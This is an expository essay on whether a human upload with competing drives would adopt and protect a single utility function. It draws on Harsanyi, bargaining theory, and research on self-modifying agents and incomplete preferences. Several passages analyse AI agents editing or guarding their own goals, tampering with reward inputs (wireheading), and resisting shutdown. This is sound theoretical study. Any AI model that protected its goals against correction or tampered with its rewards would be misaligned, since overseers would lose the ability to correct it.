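"Agreement" is shorthand here, since a drive for sleep can't literally agree to anything. Some other part of the upload, probably its planning system, would have to compare the scores and make the edit. But since the edit raises every drive's score, no drive would give the upload a motive to reject it.

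The edit also has to remove the vote. Otherwise, if the die picks the paper, the social and rest drives would outvote the work drive, because both score sleep higher than the paper, and the upload would go to bed. Even before the roll, the upload would choose the friend over the lottery, because the work drive scores the friend at 6 and the lottery at 5.33, and the social drive scores them at 10 and 4.67. A living person who made this resolution would need willpower, or somebody to hold them to it, whereas the upload could delete the voting code.

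The lottery also maximises a utility function. Give the work, social and rest drives weights of 19, 16 and 21:

- A: 19×10 + 16×0 + 21×4 = 274
- B: 19×6 + 16×10 + 21×0 = 274
- C: 19×0 + 16×4 + 21×10 = 274

Each option has a weighted total of 274, so every lottery over them does too. No lottery over these options can therefore raise one drive's score without lowering another's, because its weighted total would then exceed 274. Always seeing the friend, for example, would give the upload the highest unweighted total, 16, but would leave the rest drive with 0. The only waste in the cycle is therefore what the upload loses by switching. All three drives gain when that loss ends, but they have no common interest in what should replace the cycle.

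Bargaining theory offers ways to choose a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed picking the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by 1.5 doesn't change the result, so Nash's rule avoids the need for a common unit, which makes adding the drives' scores doubtful. Suppose each drive loses one point per evening to switching. Without a deal the drives average 4.33, 3.67 and 3.67, and Nash's rule gives a lottery with about a 32 per cent chance of the paper, 35 per cent of the friend and 33 per cent of sleep.

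The bargain looks fair, but its outcome depends on what the upload would do without a deal. If it would go to bed every night, the rest drive would already have its maximum score of 10. Any other arrangement would lower that score, so there would be no deal to make. An upload's bargain with itself could therefore preserve whatever relative strengths its drives happened to have when it gained access to its code.

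The drives can gain more if they bargain over many evenings at once. Suppose that on Monday, with a deadline near, working late is worth 8 points to the work drive and going to bed is worth 2 to the rest drive. On Tuesday these values are reversed. Tossing a coin each night would give each drive an expected 5 points over the two nights, but working on Monday and sleeping on Tuesday would give each drive 8. A fixed exchange rate of one work point to one rest point leads to this better arrangement, but a rate that changes from night to night may not.

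The strongest reason to expect bargaining to produce a utility function concerns plans that cover every situation the upload might meet. If no other plan, or lottery between plans, would improve one drive's expected score without reducing another's, then the plan maximises some weighted sum of the drives' scores, with the same weights in every situation. A mind that had made all the beneficial trades between its drives would therefore behave as if it had one scale of value.

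Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives a related rule, called the resource balance principle. An agent should divide computation, storage and effort among its subsystems so that a little more of a resource would add the same expected utility in any of them. If another hour of processing would do more good in the upload's research than in its social life, the upload should move the hour to research. But to follow this rule, the upload must already be able to compare good research with good company on one scale, which it can't do before the bargain.

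### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what a utility function that respects the members of a group must look like. He had a society of people in mind, but the theorem applies equally well to drives. It makes three assumptions:

- Each drive's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The preferences of the upload as a whole also satisfy them.
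- If every drive is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the upload.

It follows that the upload's utility function U is a weighted sum of the drives' utility functions, plus a constant:

U(x) = w₁·u_work(x) + w₂·u_social(x) + w₃·u_rest(x) + c.

If the upload also prefers one lottery to another whenever all its drives do, none of the weights has to be negative.

By the third assumption, U depends only on the three drives' scores for an option. For a gamble with equal chances of two outcomes, each drive's score is midway between its scores for the outcomes, and the upload's utility is midway between its utilities for them. U must therefore turn midpoints of scores into midpoints of utility. The same reasoning applies to gambles with any other odds, with weighted averages in place of midpoints, so U must be a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant.

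The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which is the one in dispute. The voting upload satisfies the first and third but not the second. Harsanyi's theorem therefore shows what form a utility function takes if a mind with several drives acquires one and respects its drives in doing so, but not that the mind must acquire one. Some critics reject the requirement of complete preferences in particular, and think a mind of many parts can do without them. The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the weights, on which the upload's eventual goals would depend.

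The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second assumption rules out a concern for fairness. His objection applies to the die. An upload might well prefer rolling it to any of the three fixed evenings, because rolling gives every drive a chance. But the expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its prizes, so it can't be higher than all of them. An upload that strictly prefers rolling the die therefore has no utility function over evenings, even though every drive gains when the die replaces the cycle. It could still have a utility function over whole months that assigns higher utility to months with a mixture of work, company and sleep.

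Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees about the probabilities, but the parts of a brain may disagree about them. A habit can reflect an old estimate after the planning system has updated its own. When both favour the same gamble for incompatible reasons, their agreement is poor evidence that the gamble is good.

### Why an agent would guard its goals

The second step of the argument assumes that the upload has settled on a utility function. Omohundro applies the reasoning behind Gandhi's refusal of the pill to every edit that an agent or its successors might make, and concludes that a self-modifying agent should make its utility function explicit and protect it from change.

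Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The argument covers only final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. For example, an upload that wants to stay close to a friend should readily drop its plan to phone on Sunday when it learns that the friend is travelling. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more basic than survival. Software can make exact copies of itself, and if a copy has the same goals, losing the original need not set those goals back. He notes that most people would see the loss differently because survival is usually one of their final goals.

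Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that rewards it for changing that function. It might also discard part of its function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a case in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when taking it would harm the agent, and reveals the change to its rivals. This makes its threat credible and may deter them. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify the change, so that they would offer it deals they otherwise wouldn't. He adds that both other people and the agent itself may have preferences about what the agent's goals are.

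Commitments could matter a great deal to an upload, because a trading partner could examine the software that contains its motives. They could also matter to the bargain between drives, because the upload could make its die roll binding by adding a desire to honour the result.

### Three agents and one edit

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's informal argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three natural ways of designing an agent.

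In their model, an agent takes one action at each step. Part of the action affects the world, and the other part selects the policy or the utility function the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the next step counts γ times as much as the current one, the step after that γ² times as much, and so on.

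Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Should it type the command?

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent expects an average of 0.6 per step if it does not edit itself, for a total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the edit it would have no reason to play well, so suppose it would then average 0.1 by its original utility function. The three kinds of agent differ in which utility function they use to judge the future and in whether they foresee how the edit would change their behaviour.

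| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Value of no edit | Value of the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later utility function | Its current policy | 6 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its edited policy | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent judges by the right standard but assumes that it will keep playing as it does now, so the edit appears to make no difference. The realistic agent expects 0.6 at this step, while it still follows its old policy, and 0.1 at each later step, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5.

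Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant function is always optimal, and in the worst case the edited agent cares only about staying in operation to enjoy that constant utility. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will be equally good as judged by its original utility function. It can still make harmless edits, such as one that lets it think faster.

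Their theorem covers the agent's utility function but not the information the function relies on. The chess agent might keep its goals but tamper with the chessboard program to receive high rewards without winning. Likewise, an upload could keep its wish to finish the paper but edit its senses so that it saw a finished one. Omohundro thinks an agent avoids this problem if its utility function concerns what happens in the world rather than the reading on an internal counter.

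A realistic agent can also preserve its utility function too well. If its designers intended the function to change as the agent learned, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. An upload that came to satisfy the theorem at twenty-five would have a reason to avoid acquiring the values it would otherwise have had at fifty.

### Would a human upload meet the conditions?

A later survey, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), gives three conditions for the result. The agent must plan with a model of the world and judge future scenarios by its current utility function. It must be able to predict how self-modification would affect its future policy. Its utility function must not itself favour self-modification.

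A human upload would only partly meet the first condition, which model-free agents violate. Its planning system uses a model, but its habits do not. An upload that enjoyed editing its mood might start doing so out of habit, without predicting the consequences. Omohundro mentions rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food and sex. An upload with access to the corresponding parts of its own brain could stimulate them even more directly.

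People's planning isn't always realistic in the required sense either, because they sometimes judge a possible future by how satisfied they would be in it, which is the hedonistic standard. An upload offered an edit that would leave it perfectly content with an unfinished paper might refuse because the paper would remain unfinished, or accept because it would stop minding. The first condition also presupposes a current utility function to judge by, which the voting upload does not have, so the argument that an upload would keep a utility function depends on first showing that it would acquire one.

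The second condition is that the agent knows what the edit will do, as Gandhi did with his pill. An upload that changed the strengths of some connections in its emulated brain might have no idea what the effect would be, since engineers could build a working emulation without understanding how the brain produces motives. It could try the edit on a copy first, but a month's trial would be unlikely to reveal an effect that takes ten years to appear. How well an upload met this condition would depend on the state of neuroscience and on how long it was willing to test each edit.

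Humans fail the third condition most clearly. In Everitt and colleagues' model, utility depends only on what the agent does and perceives in the world, not on which edits it has made. A man who wants to be compassionate, and not just do everything a compassionate person would do, has a preference that the model leaves out. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child, expecting that they will come to love it for its own sake, though they may not particularly value the future child yet or even like children.

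One could reply that such people preserve their goals at a higher level. Bostrom suggests that a parent may already value becoming someone who cares about another person in this way, or may value experiences and a social role that bring the change with them. In either case, the parent's new love serves something they already wanted, and a utility function that included that want could stay fixed.

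This reply doesn't cover changes that weren't chosen on the basis of an earlier preference. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. An upload with the same attitude would have little motive to lock its values in place, even if it could. He also warns that uploading or later enhancement could corrupt a person's goals. Preserving goals would then work against the original person, because the upload would be protecting the corrupted ones.

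### When small mistakes grow

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent always takes the best available action. No human does, and running on a computer would not by itself make an upload do so. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the same model of self-modification but allow the agent to make mistakes, and find that one kind of mistake can grow exponentially.

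Their main case is an agent they call an ε-optimiser. Its choice may fall short of the best one, but by no more than ε, measured in total discounted utility from that point on. Without self-modification, an agent that meets this standard at every step never has more than ε to lose. With self-modification, an agent that meets the standard only at the start can, after t steps, have adopted a policy that loses as much as

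min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) ),

where 1/(1−γ) is the most utility that any agent could get.

The first term comes from discounting. Suppose the agent adopts a policy that will make it lose δ from step t onwards. When it decides at the first step, that loss counts for only γ^(t−1)·δ. An ε-optimiser may accept the change if this is no more than ε, so it may accept a larger loss if the loss is further off.

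An upload that makes one decision a day with γ = 0.99 can get at most 100 points. If ε is 1, each choice falls short of the best by at most 1 point, or 1 per cent of the maximum. After 69 days its policy may be losing 2 points, after about 230 days 10 points, and after about 460 days all 100. With γ = 0.9 and the same 1 per cent error, it could lose everything in about 44 days. A less patient upload deteriorates faster because it gives less weight to the later effects of its edits.

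The corresponding bounds for other imperfections do not grow over time. If an agent always optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1−γ). With an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it loses no more than 2 points out of 100, however long it runs. Errors in its beliefs can cause much larger losses. If its probabilities are off by just 0.001, the bound is about 18 points. This bound also stays fixed, because the agent continues to do what seems best given its slightly mistaken beliefs and won't adopt a policy that looks worse to it. The same holds for an agent that discounts too steeply.

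These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimiser would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and that nobody corrects it. Shulman suggests regularly replacing working copies with fresh ones from a saved state, which would break the chain of edits before the errors grew. The agent that Tětek and colleagues describe also doesn't explicitly know that it is fallible, and they ask whether one that could reason about its imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself. A human upload would at least know that it had made bad decisions before.

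How serious the exponential bound is also depends on when we measure the loss. Judged from the first day, with later days discounted, the upload never loses more than ε. The damage appears only when we judge its situation on day 460 by the standard of day 460. An upload that truly cared that little about the distant future would have no objection on the first day, though its later self might object seriously to the results.

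### An agent that wants to change its future self

Everitt, Tětek and their colleagues all use a constant discount factor, which is called exponential discounting. Tětek and colleagues describe it as the only scheme that treats every moment alike and still gives consistent preferences over time. Psychologists often describe human impatience with a hyperbolic curve instead, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. An agent that discounts this way has a reason to edit itself even if it has one set of goals, plans well and makes no mistakes.

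Suppose the upload values a reward due in d days at 1/(1 + d) of its full size. It can have 10 points on day 10 or 15 points on day 11. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and the larger one 15/12 = 1.25, so the upload plans to wait. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one 15/2 = 7.5, so the upload takes the 10 points. If it instead discounted exponentially, multiplying a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, the larger reward would be worth more on both days, at 4.71 against 3.49 on day 0 and 13.5 against 10 on day 10.

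On day 0 the upload can foresee its change of mind, and by its present standard the change is a mistake, so it would like to rewrite its future self. It wants a successor that keeps using the weights the upload gives each date on day 0, such as 1/11 for day 10 and 1/12 for day 11. That successor is neither an exponential discounter nor a hyperbolic discounter that measures delays from the current day.

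If the upload waited until day 10 to make the edit, it would fix different weights, 1 for day 10 and 1/2 for day 11, and would take the smaller reward. The two versions differ only in the weight they give to particular dates, but like the man and the wolf, each would like to make its own priorities permanent. Whichever edit came first would make the upload's preferences consistent over time and so give it a reason to refuse the other edit.

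## The view that a mind of many parts can stay a committee

If the upload's drives struck a bargain, it would set how much of one drive's goal could be traded for another's, which would give the upload a utility function. The drives could instead stay separate, each able to veto a change of plan. Some writers hold that such a mind can be fully consistent without maximising anything. Their critics think it would still lose out in other ways and would remove the vetoes if it could.

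### A committee orders pizza

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the idea in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines someone who prefers any topping to plain cheese, and mushroom and pepperoni together to either alone, but who won't swap either one for the other. These preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can charge this person for a series of trades that ends with the pizza they started with.

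We could still assign numbers that never contradict a preference, such as 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. The numbers are only partly informative, because swapping those for pepperoni and mushroom would not contradict any preference. The economist Robert Aumann proved a similar result for lotteries in 1962. Without completeness, an agent still has a utility function that gives a higher number to whatever it prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. A person might prefer cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefer the gamble when tea is likely, but be unable to name the odds at which the preference changes.

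Wentworth instead describes the pizza eater as a committee. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and the committee accepts a change only if it makes neither of them worse off. He argues that committees of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizza eater.

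The upload whose drives must all agree is already such a committee. Suppose its friend offers to cook, which makes the evening one point better for every drive. This is option B+.

| | A: finish the paper | B: see a friend | B+: see a friend who cooks | C: sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work drive | 10 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Social drive | 0 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Rest drive | 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The committee prefers B+ to B but has no preference between A and either of them. No ordinary utility function fits this pattern. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, A would have the same utility as both B and B+, so B and B+ would have equal utility, which contradicts the committee's preference for B+.

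The committee model also covers gambles. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other axioms but may violate completeness correspond to a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. So the upload would swap a guaranteed B for a 95 per cent chance of B+ and a 5 per cent chance of A, because the expected utilities for its drives would be 7.15, 10.45 and 1.15, none lower than under B. With only a 90 per cent chance of B+, the social drive's expected utility would be 9.9, which is lower than under B, so the upload would not make the swap.

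The parts of a mind may also rely on different probabilities, as a habit and a plan sometimes do. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops the completeness assumption from a standard theory in which an agent's choices reveal both its probabilities and its utilities. The agent's preferences are then represented by a convex set of expected utilities, which contains every mixture of its elements.

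The committee model also covers choices that depend on history. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. An observer can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as two different states, but the traveller never gets to choose between them. In financial markets, the same prices can likewise lead to different trades, depending on how earlier trades distributed wealth among the traders. Economists have found that a market generally has no utility function of its own. Two copies of the upload with identical drives could answer the same question differently because one was on its way to the friend and the other was already at its desk.

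Wentworth would bet that if a future AI calculated the preferences contained in a complete map of a person's neural connections, it would find several negotiating optimisers rather than one, though he doubted that either picture was complete. One reader objected that people who act against their own plans look more like a tug-of-war than a committee that needs unanimity. Another answered that perhaps only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision have a veto over it.

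### Two ways to lose

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead it to follow a dominated strategy in two ways.

In the first test, the upload starts with B+ and can trade it for A, and then A for B. It has no preference against either trade. If it treats a lack of preference as permission, it may make both trades and end up with B when it could have kept B+.

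In the second test, the upload starts with B and can trade it for A. If it accepts, it can later trade A for B+. An upload that trades only when all its drives agree refuses the first trade, because the social drive's score would fall from 10 to 0. It therefore keeps B, although the two trades would have given it B+.

The veto protects the upload in the first test because the social drive also blocks the move from B+ to A. In the second test, however, the same veto keeps the upload from getting the better evening.

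### Does avoiding losses require a utility function?

Writers on AI safety had long claimed that theorems show an agent must maximise expected utility or risk playing dominated strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied that any such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but does not address losses. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

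One critic replied with a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps cannot have circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it does not rule out incomplete preferences. Incompleteness also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

Gustafsson also gives a money-pump argument for completeness itself, which has the same form as the first test. Thornley replies that the upload need not lose. It could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading B+ for A, it would then refuse to trade A for B. It has no preference between A and B, so by its own standards it loses nothing by refusing.

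Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can work backwards from them. Such an agent gives up its earlier options only if at least one later option, X, is no worse than any of them. Suppose the policy ruled out a later option, Y, that the agent preferred to X. Then Y would have to be worse than something the agent had given up, and since X is worse than Y, X would be worse than that option too. But X is no worse than any option the agent gave up, so the policy cannot rule out Y.

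The policy requires the upload to remember which options it has turned down. If someone restored it from a backup made before the first trade and then gave it A, it would not know that it had turned down B+, and it might accept B.

### A contract to fill the gaps

Wentworth changed his mind because of the second test. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit the AI safety researcher Nate Soares with the argument that a committee's members would do better to make a contract. In their example, John ranks pizza toppings in the order pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, while David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, they could get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

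The upload is in the same position, with plan A in place of the anchovy. Suppose it starts with plan B on fifty of a hundred evenings and plan A on the other fifty. Whenever it has B, somebody suggests A, and whenever it has A, somebody later suggests B+. Under the veto rule it refuses every suggestion, and the work, social and rest drives average scores of 8, 5 and 2.

Suppose the social drive gives up its veto on moving from B to A. In return, a coin toss before the first evening decides whether the work and rest drives give up theirs on moving from A to B+. The upload then spends every evening at B+ if the coin lands heads, or on the paper if it lands tails. Before the toss, the drives' expected scores are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, so each gains half a point.

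The coin keeps the expected number of evenings at A unchanged, so the contract's only effect is to turn evenings at B into evenings at B+. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some probabilities will always achieve this when an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Once the coin has landed, a utility function fits the upload's preferences over A, B and B+, with either B+ first, A second and B last, or A and B+ tied above B. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them.

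Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. The members must agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find odds that suit them all. Bargaining could also break down and leave the gaps in place. The members are also inconsistent about time, because they judge each trade as though no other would follow but sign the contract for its effect on later trades. Wentworth and Lorell defend this inconsistency as realistic in some cases, such as when evolution or a designer shapes a short-sighted agent in advance.

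### Planning ahead without a contract

Thornley replied that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he called a myopic veto rule. He proposed instead that an agent should look ahead and never make a sequence of trades if another available sequence would end at least as well by all its utility functions and better by at least one. The agent can choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

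In the second test, this rule excludes staying with B, because going through A to B+ is better for every drive. Over the hundred evenings, the upload could go from B to B+ on the fifty that start with B, and stay with A on the other fifty. That gives the same average scores as the contract, without using a coin or changing its preferences. Thornley argued that an agent that looks ahead does not need the contract, while one that doesn't look ahead never notices what it has missed, and so has no motive to change.

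Wentworth objected that even an agent that looks ahead may not know which offers will come. Thornley answered that the agent can treat the unknown offers as a gamble. Suppose that if the upload trades B for A, B+ will become available with a probability of one half. Trading then gives the drives expected scores of 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, compared with 6, 10 and 0 for keeping B. The social drive's expected score would fall from 10 to 5.5, so keeping B is not a dominated choice, even though half the time the upload could have had B+. If the chance of B+ were 95 per cent, all three expected scores would be higher with the trade, so the upload should make it.

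Sami Petersen then proved a general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent with incomplete preferences is invulnerable, meaning it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, if it follows his rule, which slightly amends one by the philosopher Richard Bradley to cover a series of choices. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given its present preferences and picks any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of these plans. The preferences may also be intransitive, but no cycle can contain a strict preference, so the result does not cover the voting upload.

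Petersen shows that the rule protects an agent from these losses whether it makes a fresh plan at every step or predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. Only the first method requires that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that makes one plan and sticks to it can also avoid these losses, though it may sometimes have to act against its preferences at the time.

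This leaves a subtler worry, which Petersen calls trammelling. Each option the agent turns down rules out others later, so its choices might gradually come to resemble those of an agent with complete preferences. Suppose the upload chooses A over B+ and then unexpectedly has to choose between B and C. It has no preference between them, but it must take C because B is worse than the B+ it turned down.

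Petersen finds a limit to this when the unexpected developments are new choices and involve no chance events. He sorts options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. The agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. For the upload, the classes are {A}, {B, B+} and {C}, and the options that stay open are A, B+ and C. When the agent knows the possible sequences of choices in advance, Petersen gives a conceptual argument against trammelling, not a proof.

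Wentworth suspected that the rule only moves the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replied that picking a plan does not show a preference for it, since the same agent might pick another if it faced the same set of plans again.

They partly answer different questions. Suppose an upload can randomise, and it picks a plan that no other plan or lottery would improve on for every drive at once. That plan maximises some weighted sum of the drives' scores, so anyone who watched the upload carry it out could describe the upload as a maximiser. But if it picks the plan at random, two copies started from the same saved state could pick plans that correspond to different weights. No single set of weights would then predict what both copies will do, although a psychologist might need to observe both to find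 that out.

### Unexploited or reflectively stable?

Being safe from losses does not make an upload reflectively stable. The veto upload, for example, passes the first test without any planning, but if it could edit itself and foresaw the second test, each of its drives would gain from changing the upload's rule.

An upload that follows Thornley's or Petersen's rule has no such reason to change, because no edit to its preferences would give it an outcome it likes better than the ones it can already reach. But it has no strong reason to resist an edit either. Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill does not apply, because an edit that made the upload prefer A to B would lead it to choose A over B, which is not bad by its present preferences. Thornley concedes this and counts it as a serious limitation of his own proposal to use gaps in an AI's preferences to keep the AI from resisting shutdown.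 Like the satisficer, the upload might as easily become a maximiser as stay as it is.

Some edits would still be mistakes. If the upload closed its gaps one at a time, it might come to prefer B to A, and later A to B+. Since it already prefers B+ to B, its preferences would then form a cycle. A careful upload would check each change against its other preferences, and might decide that a harmless gap was not worth closing.

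A human upload might also want to fill gaps in its preferences because it dislikes being undecided. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* gives an axiomatic model in which a single unresolved comparison among a set of options can make the whole set less attractive. The model shows that such an aversion can be stated consistently, but not how strong it is in people. If a person felt it strongly, their upload could stop being a committee just to avoid being undecided.

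### Whether the members are real

Even if an upload kept the gaps in its preferences, they would not prove that it had separate parts. One reader of *Why Subagents?* worried that the argument proves too much, since theories that divide the mind into subagents usually mean something more substantial than incomplete preferences. Petersen likewise says that his results do not rely on subagents. They apply to a single agent with one incomplete set of preferences.

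The upload shows how far the members of a committee can be from the parts of a mind. To reproduce its preferences over A, B, B+ and C, we need only two imaginary members:

- one ranks the options A, B+, B, C, from best to worst
- the other ranks them C, B+, B, A.

The two members agree that B+ is better than B and disagree about every other pair, just as the committee of three does. The first ranks the options as the work drive does, but the second's ranking matches none of the three drives. An observer would learn more from the upload's preferences over gambles on these four options, because two members could not reproduce all of those preferences. Even then, the observer would have found three standards of value, and a single piece of software might apply all three.

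A single planner without separate parts could behave in the same way if its exchange rate between goals were vague. Thornley describes someone choosing between careers who gives love a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and money the rest. A career that scores 10 for money and 0 for love is worth 6 if love's weight is 0.4, and 4 if it is 0.6. A career with the opposite scores is worth 4 and 6 respectively. The person has no preference between the two careers, and still has none if the first career's money score rises to 11.

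Wentworth accepts that a mind can behave like a committee without being built like one, but he conjectures that evolution would tend to produce both together. Changing the strengths of existing subagents produces another committee, which still has no cycles, whereas a random change to some other design would probably introduce waste. This is a reason to look for separate parts in an upload, but only a scan or an experiment could confirm them.

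### What separate parts might be good for

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains much of human self-control as bargaining between a person's successive motives. No agreement can bind these motives, because the one that is strongest today will be gone tomorrow. But a person who sees today's choice as a precedent can follow a personal rule, and keeping the rule then serves each motive.

For example, the upload that discounts a reward due in d days to 1/(1 + d) of its size would take 10 points today over 15 tomorrow if it faced the choice only once. If it instead expects to face the choice every two days, eight times in all, and believes that whatever it does today it will do every time, then always taking the smaller reward is worth 20.2 points to it today and always waiting is worth 20.4, so it waits. It is as impatient as before, and it keeps waiting only while it believes that one lapse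 would lead to others. It can wait without an edit that gives it a lasting utility function, though it might well prefer the edit if it stopped trusting itself.

Experiments with artificial learners give more direct evidence that separate parts can help. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent had four internal levels, like thirst or blood sugar, which started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. It had to keep all four at 5 for 30,000 steps while seeing only the nearest squares.

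One kind of agent had a single neural network and a single reward that combined all four needs. The other had four networks, each rewarded for only one need. Each of the four put a value on every possible move, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total. Both kinds had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million.

The single network needed a carefully chosen initial period of random exploration, and did better as that period grew longer. The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration to match or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions serve as exploration for the others, because the water module learns about new places whenever the food module is in control.

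Halfway through a second test, the researchers fixed one need's level at 20, far above anything the agents had encountered. The modular agents kept the other three needs under control, but the single networks were disrupted and showed no clear recovery.

Part of this difference may come from the reward formula rather than from having one network. The single agent's reward was the fall in the square root of the summed fourth powers of its four deviations from target. When its other needs were met, bringing one level from 2 points off target to 1 earned it a reward of 3. Once another level was stuck 15 points off target, the same improvement earned it only about 0.03, while the modular agent's network for the need being improved still received 3.

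The same research group tested more environments and larger numbers of needs in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The modular agents again explored without being told to, coped better with changing surroundings, and kept meeting their needs as the number of conflicting needs grew. The paper suggests this may help explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves.

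These agents added up their modules' values and gave no module a veto. The researchers judged both designs by one number, the average total distance of the internal levels from their targets. So the experiments suggest that separate parts help an agent learn to meet several needs, even when success has a single measure. An upload that had settled on one utility function might therefore have good reason to keep its drives separate, because merging them into a single score could make it slower to adapt when its circumstances changed.

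## The view that human values have no fixed form to settle into

In the example of the upload with three drives, each evening has a definite score under each drive, and the dispute so far has been about how to combine the scores. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that people have such scores before they choose. In their view, people work out many of their preferences only when they need them, the result depends on the circumstances, and their underlying values keep changing. If so, there is no fixed set of preferences for a utility function to summarise, and an upload trying to work out its own utility function would have to invent part of it.

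### Preferences made while choosing

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced the best-known evidence for this in the early 1970s. They showed people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In each pair, one bet offered a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet over the second but put a higher price on the second.

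A common explanation is that people attend to different things depending on how the question is asked. When choosing between bets, they attend mostly to the chance of winning, but when pricing a bet, they start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, meaning that people form them during the task instead of looking up a stored value.

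A researcher could repeat the experiment on an upload by starting two copies from the same saved state, then asking one to choose between the bets and the other to price them. If their answers conflicted, the researcher would have found two procedures for producing answers, but no value for each bet that both procedures estimate.

Some preferences, such as preferring ten dollars to five, don't have to be constructed. Construction matters most when the options are unfamiliar or when people have to weigh one good against another, such as a finished paper against a friend's company.

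### How attention can decide a choice

Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, describes step by step how a preference might form. Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* builds it up from ordinary expected utility theory. The decision maker attends to one payoff at a time, and each moment of attention moves a running total towards one of the options. When the total reaches a threshold, the decision maker acts. Important decisions have higher thresholds and so take longer. Past experience can also make the total start closer to one option than the other.

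Suppose the upload is choosing between the paper (A) and the friend (B), and its attention moves from drive to drive. The work drive scores the paper 10 and the friend 6, so each moment of attention to work moves the total 4 points towards the paper. Each moment of attention to rest also moves it 4 points towards the paper, and each moment of attention to the social drive moves it 10 points towards the friend. In the table, positive totals favour the paper and negative totals favour the friend.

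| Moment | Attention on | Change | Total, starting at 0 | Total, starting at −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
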